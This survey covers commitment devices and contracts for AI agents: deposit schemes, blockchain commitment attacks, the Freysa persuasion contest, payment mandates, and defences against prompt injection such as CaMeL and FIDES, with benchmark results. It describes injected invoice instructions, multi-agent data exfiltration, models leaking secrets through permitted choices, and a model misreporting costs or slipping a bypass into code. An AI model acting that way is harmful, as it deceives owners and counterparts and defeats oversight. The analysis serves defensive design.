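If 10% of reports are wrong, the deposit has to exceed 2.5, and a cooperator loses about 0.25 on average. If a third of reports are wrong, the deposit has to exceed 6, and a cooperator loses more than 2 on average, so cooperators do no better than the 1 they would get from mutual defection.

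The contract could pay a forfeited deposit to the other player instead of destroying it. This would compensate the victim, but the deposit should then stay below 3. With a deposit of 4, a player would get 4 if the other defected and only 3 if both cooperated, so it would have a reason to provoke a defection or report one falsely.

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) finds that agents based on language models break agreements when convenient. Prompts that forbid this reduce the problem but often lower utility substantially. The paper concludes that reliable compliance will probably need real institutional incentives.

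### The proposal for decentralised commitment devices

Much research on cooperation between AI systems assumes that somebody enforces the agents' commitments. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) propose studying this assumption and testing cooperative AI methods on public ledgers, where people and programs already make binding commitments with large sums at stake. They argue that opponents with real money to gain will look for weaknesses that might not appear in a laboratory game. The paper argues from examples and reports no experiments with agents.

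In one of its examples, two cars meet at a crossroads, and a mediator sends a random signal that tells each car to drive fast, drive cautiously or stop. A car that follows its signals earns about 4.3 on average. When the signal tells one car to stop and the other to drive cautiously, the cautious car gets 6 but could get 7 by driving fast. A contract that destroys more than 1 of a car's payoff whenever it disobeys would remove this incentive, just as a deposit above 2 does in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

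The contract doesn't stop a car's owner from bribing the mediator. If the mediator always tells that car to drive fast and the other to stop, the car earns 7 each time, so its owner could pay a bribe of up to about 2.7 and still gain. The signals are supposed to be random, so no single signal proves that the mediator cheated. An owner could also modify the car to misread its signals.

#### Manipulating the order of transactions

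On a ledger, a block producer decides which transactions go into the next block and in what order. The producer can often see other people's transactions first, simulate their effects, and insert its own just before or after them. The standard term for the profit from this, which Sun and colleagues use, is maximal extractable value.

Suppose a wrapper has ordered 100 units at any price up to 11 each, and someone is selling 100 units at 10 each. The block producer sees the order, buys the units at 10, and sells them to the wrapper at 11. The wrapper has kept to its limit, but its owner pays 1,100 instead of 1,000, and the block producer keeps the difference.

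The order matters even more when agents race to commit. In the earlier example, the agent whose demand comes first gets 60% of the resource and the other gets 40%. If both send their contracts at about the same time, the block producer can choose whose goes first. That choice is worth 20% of the resource to either agent, so both have a reason to bribe the block producer.

Agents can sometimes hide their moves until it is too late for others to react. Each agent first publishes a hash of its move combined with a secret random number, then reveals both once everyone's hash is on the ledger. Sun and colleagues point out that such cryptographic commitments can also restrain a dishonest auctioneer, who might otherwise read all the bids and then add a false one to raise the price. However, these commitments don't prevent a block producer from leaving a transaction out.

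#### Penalties that are too small

Most devices in use rely on catching and penalising defectors, because proving in advance that an agent will comply is more complex and takes more computation. Sun and colleagues warn that penalties fail when defection is occasionally worth a great deal, and mention a loss of $20 million from such an imbalance. A deposit of 2.5 deters an agent that can gain 2 by defecting, but not one that can gain 20. A deposit large enough to deter defection in these rare cases would tie up much more money the rest of the time.

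### When the first contract works against the others

In Tennenholtz's model, the players submit their programs at the same time. On a ledger, one contract usually comes first, and its owner can use it to threaten everyone who comes later.

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach treat deploying a contract as cutting branches from a game tree, which removes some of the deploying player's own later moves. Being able to go first never hurts a player, who can always deploy an empty contract that cuts nothing, but it can hurt the other players.

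*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) illustrates this with a game in which Bob has a coin worth 1 and can keep it or give it to Alice. Alice can then trigger a disaster, which we can suppose costs each of them 10.

Without contracts, Bob keeps the coin, because Alice would only hurt herself by triggering the disaster. But if Alice first deploys a contract that triggers it automatically unless she receives the coin, Bob is better off giving it to her. Alice's payoff rises from 0 to 1, Bob's falls from 1 to 0, and the disaster never happens. If Bob had first deployed a contract that always keeps the coin, Alice's threat would have been useless.

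The deposit scheme for the Prisoner's Dilemma is open to the same tactic. Before the deadline, an agent could deploy a contract that joins the scheme only if the counterpart pays it 1.9. A counterpart that pays gets 3 − 1.9 = 1.1, still more than the 1 it gets without the scheme, and the agent gets 3 + 1.9 = 4.9. Sun and colleagues cite experiments in which learning agents came to propose contracts like this that gave them nearly all the gains from cooperation.

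#### A threat that leaves two players worse off

Landis and Schwartzbach also describe a game with three players. Alice first chooses Bob or Carol, and the chosen player then picks left or right. Each player ranks the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| Decision | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carol chooses left | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Carol chooses right | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Bob chooses left | 3 | 4 | 4 |
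| Bob chooses right | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Without contracts, Alice lets Bob decide and he chooses left, which is best for Bob and Carol. If Alice can deploy a contract before Bob does, she can commit to letting Carol decide unless Bob's contract commits him to choosing right. If Bob refuses, Carol will choose right, which is the worst outcome for him. He therefore commits to choosing right himself, which is best for Alice but leaves Bob and Carol worse off than they would be without contracts.

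Landis and Schwartzbach note that Alice's contract can require Bob to deploy one exact program text. The contract therefore doesn't have to predict what his program will do. The same check for an exact match that supports cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma here enforces a threat.

Carol can prevent this by going first with a contract that chooses left whenever Alice makes the threat. Bob can then safely refuse, and Alice has no reason to threaten him. A contract that Carol deploys last doesn't help. More generally, Landis and Schwartzbach prove that if a contract can change a game's outcome, letting one more player deploy a contract last does not make the game safe.

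#### Escrow and transaction fees

The same paper compares two escrow contracts, which hold a buyer's payment until a sale is complete. In one, the seller publishes a hash of a digital good, and both sides lock a deposit. If the buyer disputes the delivery, the contract checks the hash and takes the deposit of whoever was wrong.

Suppose the good is worth 140 to the buyer, the price is 100, and each deposit is 30. An honest sale gives the buyer 40. But the seller can first deploy a contract that sends the wrong file unless the buyer has committed to disputing the delivery. A buyer who refuses to commit gets its money back and gains nothing, while one who commits receives the right file, disputes it and loses the deposit, but still gains 10.

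The seller makes no money from this attack, since it receives 100 either way, but the proof assumes that indifferent players prefer to harm others. The other escrow contract resists the attack by having an outside judge settle disputes. The judge sometimes makes mistakes, so a seller who forces a false dispute may lose it.

A first contract can also help most of the people it pressures. In *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (2023), Landis and Schwartzbach study users who bid for space in Ethereum's next block. Under certain conditions, one user can deploy a contract that secures their own place almost for free and forces the others into a lottery for the remaining space. All the users benefit because they pay less, but the block producers lose income. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* similarly warns that better cooperation between agents may harm anyone outside the group.

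Designers can check for such attacks in small cases. For games with two players who see every earlier move, a fast algorithm finds what the first contract can achieve. With more players or hidden moves, the problem is intractable in general.

### The Freysa contest

In the Freysa contest of November 2024, a public contract held a prize, and a language model called Freysa decided whether to release it. The model had instructions never to give the money away. Anyone could pay to send it a message and try to get it to release the money.

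According to Bitcoinist, the contest began on 22 November. Messages cost about $10 at first, and the fee rose as the prize grew. The prize pool received 70% of each fee and the developers kept 30%. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reported on 29 November that a player had won after 482 attempts by 195 players.

The prize was $47,316.05, and the last message cost $449.22, according to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*. The Decoder says fees reached $4,500, but Bitcoinist gives that figure as the maximum fee. A last fee of $449.22 fits the prize better, because the average message cost about $140 if the whole prize came from 70% of the fees.

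The contract's code was public and the ledger carried out the transfer correctly. But the contract did not commit anyone to keeping the money, because in effect it paid the prize whenever the model approved. The model could either approve or refuse, so there was no worst-case guarantee. Its refusal of 481 out of 482 messages did not provide one, since a single approval was enough to empty the account.

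The designers made persuasion the point of the game, so no safeguard failed. An owner who wanted to protect the money could have added a rule that the model could not override, such as a limit of $100 a day.

### Spending limits and signed mandates

Agents that spend their owners' money now often have limits of this kind. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* describes several levels of control. The riskiest setup gives the agent an unrestricted key. A safer wallet accepts only listed contracts and amounts below a fixed limit, and a stricter one also simulates each transaction before signing it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends enforcing hard limits as close to the wallet as possible. It predicts that judging whether a trading partner is appropriate, not merely permitted, will often remain outside the ledger.

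Limits on single transactions are not enough, because an agent can make many bad ones. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) therefore combines two conditions:

L ≤ sV + f  and  W + L ≤ W_max

V is the value that leaves the wallet, excluding payments to approved recipients. L is the part of V for which the wallet receives nothing of equal value, and W is the total of earlier losses. The owner sets the permitted loss rate s, a small fixed allowance f, and the budget W_max.

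Suppose s is 1%, f is $1 and the budget is $50. An agent that swaps $1,000 of one asset for $995 of another loses $5, which is below the limit of $11. It can do this ten times before the budget runs out. But a payment to an approved recipient doesn't count as a loss, even if the recipient delivers nothing in return. Only a separate cap for each recipient limits such payments.

#### What a signed mandate enforces

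Purchasing agents can also use ordinary cards and bank accounts. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to support this in September 2025, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry group, is now developing it into a standard. The user signs a mandate, a digital document that limits what the agent may buy and how much it may spend. The agent can then complete a purchase while the user is away by signing a second mandate for the exact order.

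AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* expects the shopping agent to be a language model but requires deterministic code to check the mandates. The merchant checks the order, and the payment companies check the payment. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants to buy two concert tickets close to the main stage, for at most $1,000, as soon as they go on sale.

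| Part of the request | What the code can check | What the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Two tickets | The quantity and a list of acceptable items | Which acceptable tickets to buy |
| At most $1,000 | The amount | Whether a cheaper offer is worth waiting for |
| Close to the main stage | Only whether the tickets are on the list | Which tickets count as close, if it draws up the list |
| As soon as they go on sale | Whether the payment date is within a set period | When to look and when to buy |

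The model also works out what the user wants and drafts the mandate, and the protocol does not specify how. The user must approve the draft on a screen that no language model controls, but this helps only if the user notices any mistakes. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) finds that a purchase can pass every check in the protocol and still not match the user's request.

A mandate mainly protects the user from the agent. It gives the merchant evidence that the user authorised the purchase, but no assurance that the agent will buy anything. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) notes that the protocol defines neither escrow nor collateral, and proposes a separate layer that holds payments and settles claims. A seller that wants a buyer's agent to lose something by backing out therefore still needs a deposit.

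## What learned components can still do around the program

Even when a counterpart has confirmed that the declared program is running exactly as published, the agent's learned components can affect what the counterpart gets. A worst-case guarantee holds whatever those components return, but it covers only the behaviour it specifies, and a useful wrapper leaves many decisions to its models. They may assess whether goods arrived intact, choose among several permitted prices, answer a customer's questions, or even write the wrapper's next version.

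This influence becomes leakage when it affects outcomes that the commitment was supposed to hold fixed. Leakage can happen because the owner deliberately arranges it, a component makes a mistake, or an outsider deceives a component.

### Judging the facts that trigger the commitment

Many promises depend on a fact that no short program can check. Suppose a buyer's wrapper holds 100 in escrow and pays it to the seller if a learned inspector accepts the goods:

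```
if inspector.accepts(photos):
    pay(seller, 100)
else:
    refund(buyer)
```

The code fixes the amount and the recipient but leaves the decision to pay to the inspector. If the inspector wrongly rejects good deliveries with probability r, a promised payment of 100 is worth 100(1 − r) on average to an honest seller, and the buyer keeps the other 100r. When r is 20%, the promise is worth 80, so a seller whose goods cost 80 to make and have no other use only breaks even.

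The buyer profits from a high r as long as it keeps the rejected goods. If it has to return goods that are worth 140 to it, it loses a gain of 40 on each false rejection, so it prefers an accurate inspector. But somebody has to check that the goods were returned, and a buyer can copy software before sending it back.

Wrong acceptances also weaken a seller's incentive to be honest. Suppose a shoddy version of the goods costs 30 to make and the inspector accepts it with probability a. An honest seller earns 100(1 − r) − 80 on average and a cheat earns 100a − 30, so the honest seller earns more only if r + a is below one half. A buyer that raises r to save money gives sellers a reason to send shoddy goods.

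For protection, the seller could ask that the two sides choose an inspector model together and that the wrapper load only the model with the agreed hash. If that model wrongly rejects 5% of good deliveries, a promise to pay 100 for a good delivery is worth 95 on average.

The buyer could instead keep its own inspector and test it on a public set of deliveries that both sides consider good. An inspector that rejects 5% of good deliveries would accept 60 in a row less than 5% of the time, so a perfect score on 60 examples suggests that r is below 5%. Showing that r is below 1% takes about 300 examples.

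The wrapper could also let the seller appeal a rejected delivery by paying 10 for a human judge to examine it. If the inspector's r is 20% and the judge wrongly rejects 5% of good deliveries, an honest seller gets 80 + 0.2 × (95 − 10) = 97 on average.

| Protection | Value to an honest seller | Remaining weakness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (r = 20%) | 80 | The buyer can raise r further | None |
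| Jointly chosen inspector | 95 | The seller can practise on the model until shoddy goods pass | Agreeing on a model |
| Public test set, 60 of 60 accepted | Probably at least 95 | The inspector may recognise the test examples and treat real goods differently | Collecting examples that both sides accept |
| Appeal | 97 | Small sales are not worth an appeal | 10 per appeal, and a delay |

Collecting fresh examples after the buyer can no longer change its inspector would make the test much harder to cheat. An appeal is the best protection for expensive goods because it works even if the inspector is badly biased. If the loser must pay the fee, a false rejection also costs the buyer 10 whenever the judge overturns it.

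### Choosing among permitted options

A wrapper can limit a model to harmless options and still let it send a message by choosing among them. Suppose a seller has promised to keep a buyer's order volumes secret. The seller's pricing model takes those volumes as input and publishes one of eight permitted prices every day. A rival that knows how the model encodes the volumes in its prices can learn something about them from each price, even though every price is permitted.

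One choice among k options can distinguish k messages, which is log₂(k) bits. Over n rounds there are kⁿ possible sequences of choices, so together they carry at most

n · log₂(k) bits

A model that picks one of eight options in each of 50 rounds can send up to 150 bits, more than enough to leak a 128-bit encryption key. No encoding can exceed this bound, but k must include every choice the observer can tell apart. If the model may also decline to quote a price, k is 9 and the bound rises to about 158 bits. If it can also choose when to answer, k is higher still.

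Offering fewer options lowers the bound but wastes some of the model's skill. Suppose the best price each day is equally likely to lie anywhere between 80 and 100, the wrapper spaces the permitted prices evenly, and the model picks the nearest one:

| Permitted prices | Maximum signal over 50 rounds | Average distance from the best price |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 150 bits | 0.63 |
| 4 | 100 bits | 1.25 |
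| 2 | 50 bits | 2.50 |
| 1 | 0 bits | 5.00 |

A fixed rule can let the price vary with a public market index. Like a fixed price, such a formula reveals nothing secret, and it may come closer to the best price, though it doesn't use whatever else the model has learned.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) builds this kind of count into FIDES, a system for language-model agents. FIDES ranks a model's outputs by how much information they can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, a choice from a fixed list carries a limited amount, and free text has no limit. A policy can then allow a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted document to influence an important action, but not free text from the same document. This is part of the wider field of quantitative information-flow control, which, according to *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*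 (2026), measures how much information is revealed instead of treating leakage as all or nothing.

A few bits can still do a lot of damage. Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that strategic agents with shared conventions can use a tiny channel to send the most harmful fact available. The rival could learn from a single bit whether the buyer is about to run out of stock, and that might help it more than the other 149 bits together. The bound is therefore useful for protecting something long, such as a key or a customer list, but much less useful when one answer is enough to cause the harm.

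### Acting through channels the wrapper does not govern

A seller's wrapper might sign every contract and cap every price while a language model answers customers' questions by chat. If the model wrongly tells a buyer that a part fits the buyer's machines, the buyer loses the 95 it paid, even though the price stayed within the cap.

The seller could restrict the model to a list of prepared answers, but then the model couldn't help with unusual questions. The seller could instead make the model's statements part of the signed contract. Buyers could then rely on them, but the seller would have to pay for honest mistakes. Giving the program sole control of credentials stops the model from using other accounts, but it doesn't help with channels that the model needs for its job. For those channels, an agent needs rules about which information may travel where.

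### Information-flow designs for language-model agents

Agents built on language models read emails, web pages and messages, any of which may contain instructions that an attacker has planted. Planting such instructions is called prompt injection. For example, an invoice might contain a hidden line that tells a purchasing agent to pay a different account. Developers can train models to ignore such lines, but Willison (2025) points out in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%.

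CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, puts a readable program between the model and its tools:

1. A privileged model sees the user's request but no outside data. It writes a short program for the task in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program. When the program needs something from an email, it calls a quarantined model, which can return a value but has no access to tools.
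3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it, and keeps track of which values came from which others.
4. Before each use of a tool, a written policy checks the labels and allows or refuses the action.

If the user asks the agent to pay the latest invoice, the program might be:

```
email = get_latest_invoice()
account = quarantined_model("Find the account number", email)
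pay(account, 100)
```

A planted instruction can't add a second payment, because the privileged model wrote the program before the email was opened. It can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's account number, so the policy for `pay` refuses an account that came from an email unless that account is on the owner's list. Willison proposed the split between two models in 2023, and the labels close this gap in his design.

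CaMeL protects an owner from outsiders, but its interpreter and policies can also do the job of a commitment program, which is to protect a counterpart from the agent and its owner. For example, a policy that lets order volumes go only to the buyer they concern would restrict every channel the interpreter controls, including the chat with customers. However, a model writes a new program for each task, so the counterpart should rely on the interpreter and the policies, which stay the same.

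#### What the benchmarks show

The usual test is AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack environments, plus planted instructions meant to divert the agent. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that the original system completed 67% of the tasks.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports newer tests on a version of AgentDojo where an orchestrator hands work to several specialised agents, with 949 attacks on each model in each setup. In the middle column below, every agent runs its own copy of CaMeL. The last column adds a stricter protocol for communication between agents.

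| Model | Successful attacks without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With the stricter protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL clearly helps the models that fall for these attacks. The benchmark can't show whether it helps GPT-5.5, which resisted every attack without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, since participants in a large public competition successfully attacked every frontier model included.

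CaMeL's protection lowered agents' success rate on a set of industrial maintenance tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures occurred because the program had to cover every case before any data was available. Agents also sometimes returned data for similar machines or dates when they had none for those requested, and the program continued anyway. An escrow wrapper could pay for the wrong delivery in the same way.

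These tests used only the fixed program, without security policies, which reduce task completion further. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves the number of banking tasks it completes. Costa and colleagues found a similar trade-off for FIDES with GPT-4o, a much older model. Without policy checks, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, compared with 152 against a basic agent. With the checks on, no attacks succeeded, but FIDES completed only 52.5% of the banking tasks, compared with 98.8% for the basic agent.

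The CaMeL paper acknowledges that somebody has to write and maintain the policies. It also warns of user fatigue, where people who are constantly asked for approval begin to accept everything.

#### Where influence still gets through

CaMeL fixes which actions a program may take, but untrusted data can still determine which branch the program follows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) calls this branch steering and adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. A fake cookie notice can lead such an agent to click on an advertisement, because its program contains a step for dismissing cookie notices.

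The researchers considered two defences. One compares the screen with the page's underlying code, and the other uses a second model to check the first model's reading of the screen. They designed an attack to probe the weaknesses of each. They expect any defence here to be probabilistic, because a click has no fixed meaning that a policy could check. The inspector in the escrow example has the same weakness, since a seller who fools it gets paid through a branch that the wrapper allows.

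Guarantees can also fail when agents work together. In one of Peters-Gill and colleagues' experiments, an orchestrator asked a database agent for information on job applicants and passed a summary to a messaging agent. All three ran CaMeL. The database contained a planted instruction, which the orchestrator correctly handled as untrusted data. But when it put the summary into its request, the messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The stricter protocol sends instructions and data separately, so the model that writes the messaging agent's program never sees the data. This lowered the success rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average. A counterpart who has checked each wrapper separately should therefore also check how the wrappers exchange information.

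Garby and colleagues found gaps in how CaMeL tracks information. If a program changes a value only when an account balance is low, an unchanged value reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL misses this because it marks the value as sensitive only when the change happens. It also retries a program after a refusal, and each refusal can reveal one more bit. Garby and colleagues' system tracks information through the whole language, including programs that a model writes. It comes with a machine-checked proof that untrusted inputs cannot affect the probabilities of what an observer sees, except by stopping the program from finishing or through exceptions that the programmer has marked. On the banking tasks, it did about as well as CaMeL without policy checks and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

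Costa and colleagues chose not to block this kind of indirect influence, because doing so would rule out too many useful tasks. An observer who sees which tools their agent calls can therefore still infer a little about its secrets. Tallam and Miller add that running times and error messages can also give information away, and note that CaMeL trusts the user's request completely. That trust matters for a commitment because the user is the owner, the person the counterpart is worried about.

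### Arranging the environment beforehand

A learned component can weaken a commitment by acting before it takes effect. Suppose a seller is about to publish a price cap of 100. Its purchasing model first signs an exclusive contract with the only carrier in the region, which will charge buyers 40 for delivery and pass 30 of that back to the seller. Every later invoice stays within the cap, but the buyer pays 140 in total.

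The buyer can ask for a cap on the full delivered price, which stops this arrangement but not others. A broader remedy is a deposit that the seller loses if an auditor finds any undisclosed arrangement of this kind. If the auditor finds a quarter of them, the deposit must exceed 120 for every sale it covers to deter a seller who would gain 30 on each, and that is more than the part costs.

In *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä considers requiring agents to hide no relevant information when they commit, and finds this impossibly strict. Even tiny differences between two agents' beliefs could matter, and nobody could list them all in advance. A buyer can reduce the problem by making the promise depend on as little of the outside world as possible. For example, the seller could place the part in a warehouse the buyer trusts before the buyer spends anything. The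 seller then has to pay for storage and can't sell that part to anyone else.

### Terms the program leaves out

Even without any preparation, a wrapper that fixes one term leaves the model free to adjust the others. In the earlier example, a buyer spends 30 adapting its machinery, pays 100 for a part worth 140, and gains 10. If the seller's model switches to a cheaper material and the part is worth only 110, the buyer loses 20, even though the price is within the cap.

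The parties can add terms for the material, delivery, and so on. Each one makes the program longer and harder to read, and many depend on facts that only another learned inspector can judge.

Conditions can also be too broad. Leskelä warns of this with the example of nuclear early-warning systems, where unforeseen details such as unusual weather have led to mistaken near-launches. The designer of a simple automatic device has to anticipate everything that might trigger it.

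Some obligations are hard to state as rules about single actions. A price cap can check each sale on its own, but "every paid order ships" depends on what happens later. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, point out that CaMeL's policies judge one tool call at a time and so cannot naturally express promises of this kind. They add a check that examines the whole program before it runs. In the notation they use, the shipping promise would be

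AG(paid → AF shipped)

AG means "at every point on every path", and AF means "eventually, on every path". The system turns the program into a finite diagram of its possible steps and searches for a path that breaks the rule. If it finds one, it describes the path to the model, which tries to repair the program. To keep the diagram finite, the check treats a loop as if it may repeat any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

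This check would catch a wrapper that takes payment and has a branch with no shipping step, but it covers only what the program does, so it would miss a seller who ships an empty box. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a buyer who needs the part within ten days has to add that deadline as a separate term.

### Writing and revising the program

A model that drafts the wrapper can influence everything the wrapper leaves open, and a model that drafts updates can do so with each update. For example, a coding model might tidy up the seller's pricing code and swap the arguments of `min(100, x)`, which lets a malformed price past the cap. A person reviewing a long list of otherwise harmless edits could easily miss the swap.

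The parties can require every new version to come with a machine-checked proof that it obeys the cap. But someone has to state the promise precisely first, which is difficult for promises like "treat customers fairly".

A model may also write the formal promise. CaMeLoT can use a language model to translate a plain-English request into logical requirements. A fixed procedure rejects requirements that are malformed or refer to nonexistent tools, but it cannot detect a requirement that the model left out. The counterpart should therefore read the formal promise itself.

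A component can also affect later versions of the program through what it reports. If a pricing model overstates how much the cap is costing, the owner may decide to give notice and raise it. Keeping separate accounts would expose the overstatement but would take extra work.

### The objection that an intelligent agent remains behind the device

Leskelä sees a basic weakness in simple commitment devices. Even a robust device doesn't remove the intelligent agent that set it up, and that agent may have found a way to defect around it. Splitting an agent into readable parts may not help much either, since the agent could use a seemingly trustworthy part in underhanded ways.

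A second objection is that bargaining is difficult to separate from enforcement. An agent could train a simple delegate for a single negotiation and let the other side watch the training. But someone then has to carry out the deal, and Leskelä expects this to require a more capable agent, whose conduct is again hard to predict.

One reply is that a counterpart only needs a guarantee that covers what it stands to lose, not a prediction of everything the agent might do. With a price cap and payment on delivery, the buyer who spends 30 on its machinery to gain 10 risks only that no usable part arrives. The buyer should still go ahead if the probability p of this is below 0.25, because the expected gain, 10(1 − p), then exceeds the expected loss, 30p. If the seller also puts 30 in escrow against a failed delivery, and someone can reliably judge whether the delivery failed, the buyer no longer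 risks a loss.

The parties can sometimes reduce the stake themselves. A comment under Leskelä's survey suggests that agents could steer towards a future where many small interactions, rather than a few large ones, decide the important outcomes. A buyer ordering goods worth 1,000 could take ten deliveries worth 100 each and pay for each on arrival, so a single broken promise costs either side at most 100. This requires more shipping and inspections, and it doesn't work for something indivisible, such as adapting a machine.

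Another commenter used to think that verifying a neural network was pointless because the agent could modify itself or hand over to a successor. The commenter now thinks verification could be enough in some situations if the agent binds itself to using that network, for instance through a blockchain. This binding addresses the worry about replacement, but not the one about other channels.

The second objection is weaker when the program can enforce the deal on its own. An escrow contract that holds 100 and pays it out doesn't need a capable agent. Shipping goods does need one, although a deposit can cover the loss if the agent fails. Neither approach works if two AI systems promise not to attack each other. The program can't enforce the promise on its own because the promise restricts everything each system does, and a deposit doesn't help because a single breach could destroy the system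 that would collect it. Leskelä's objections are mostly about conflicts of this sort, where a narrow guarantee does not answer them.
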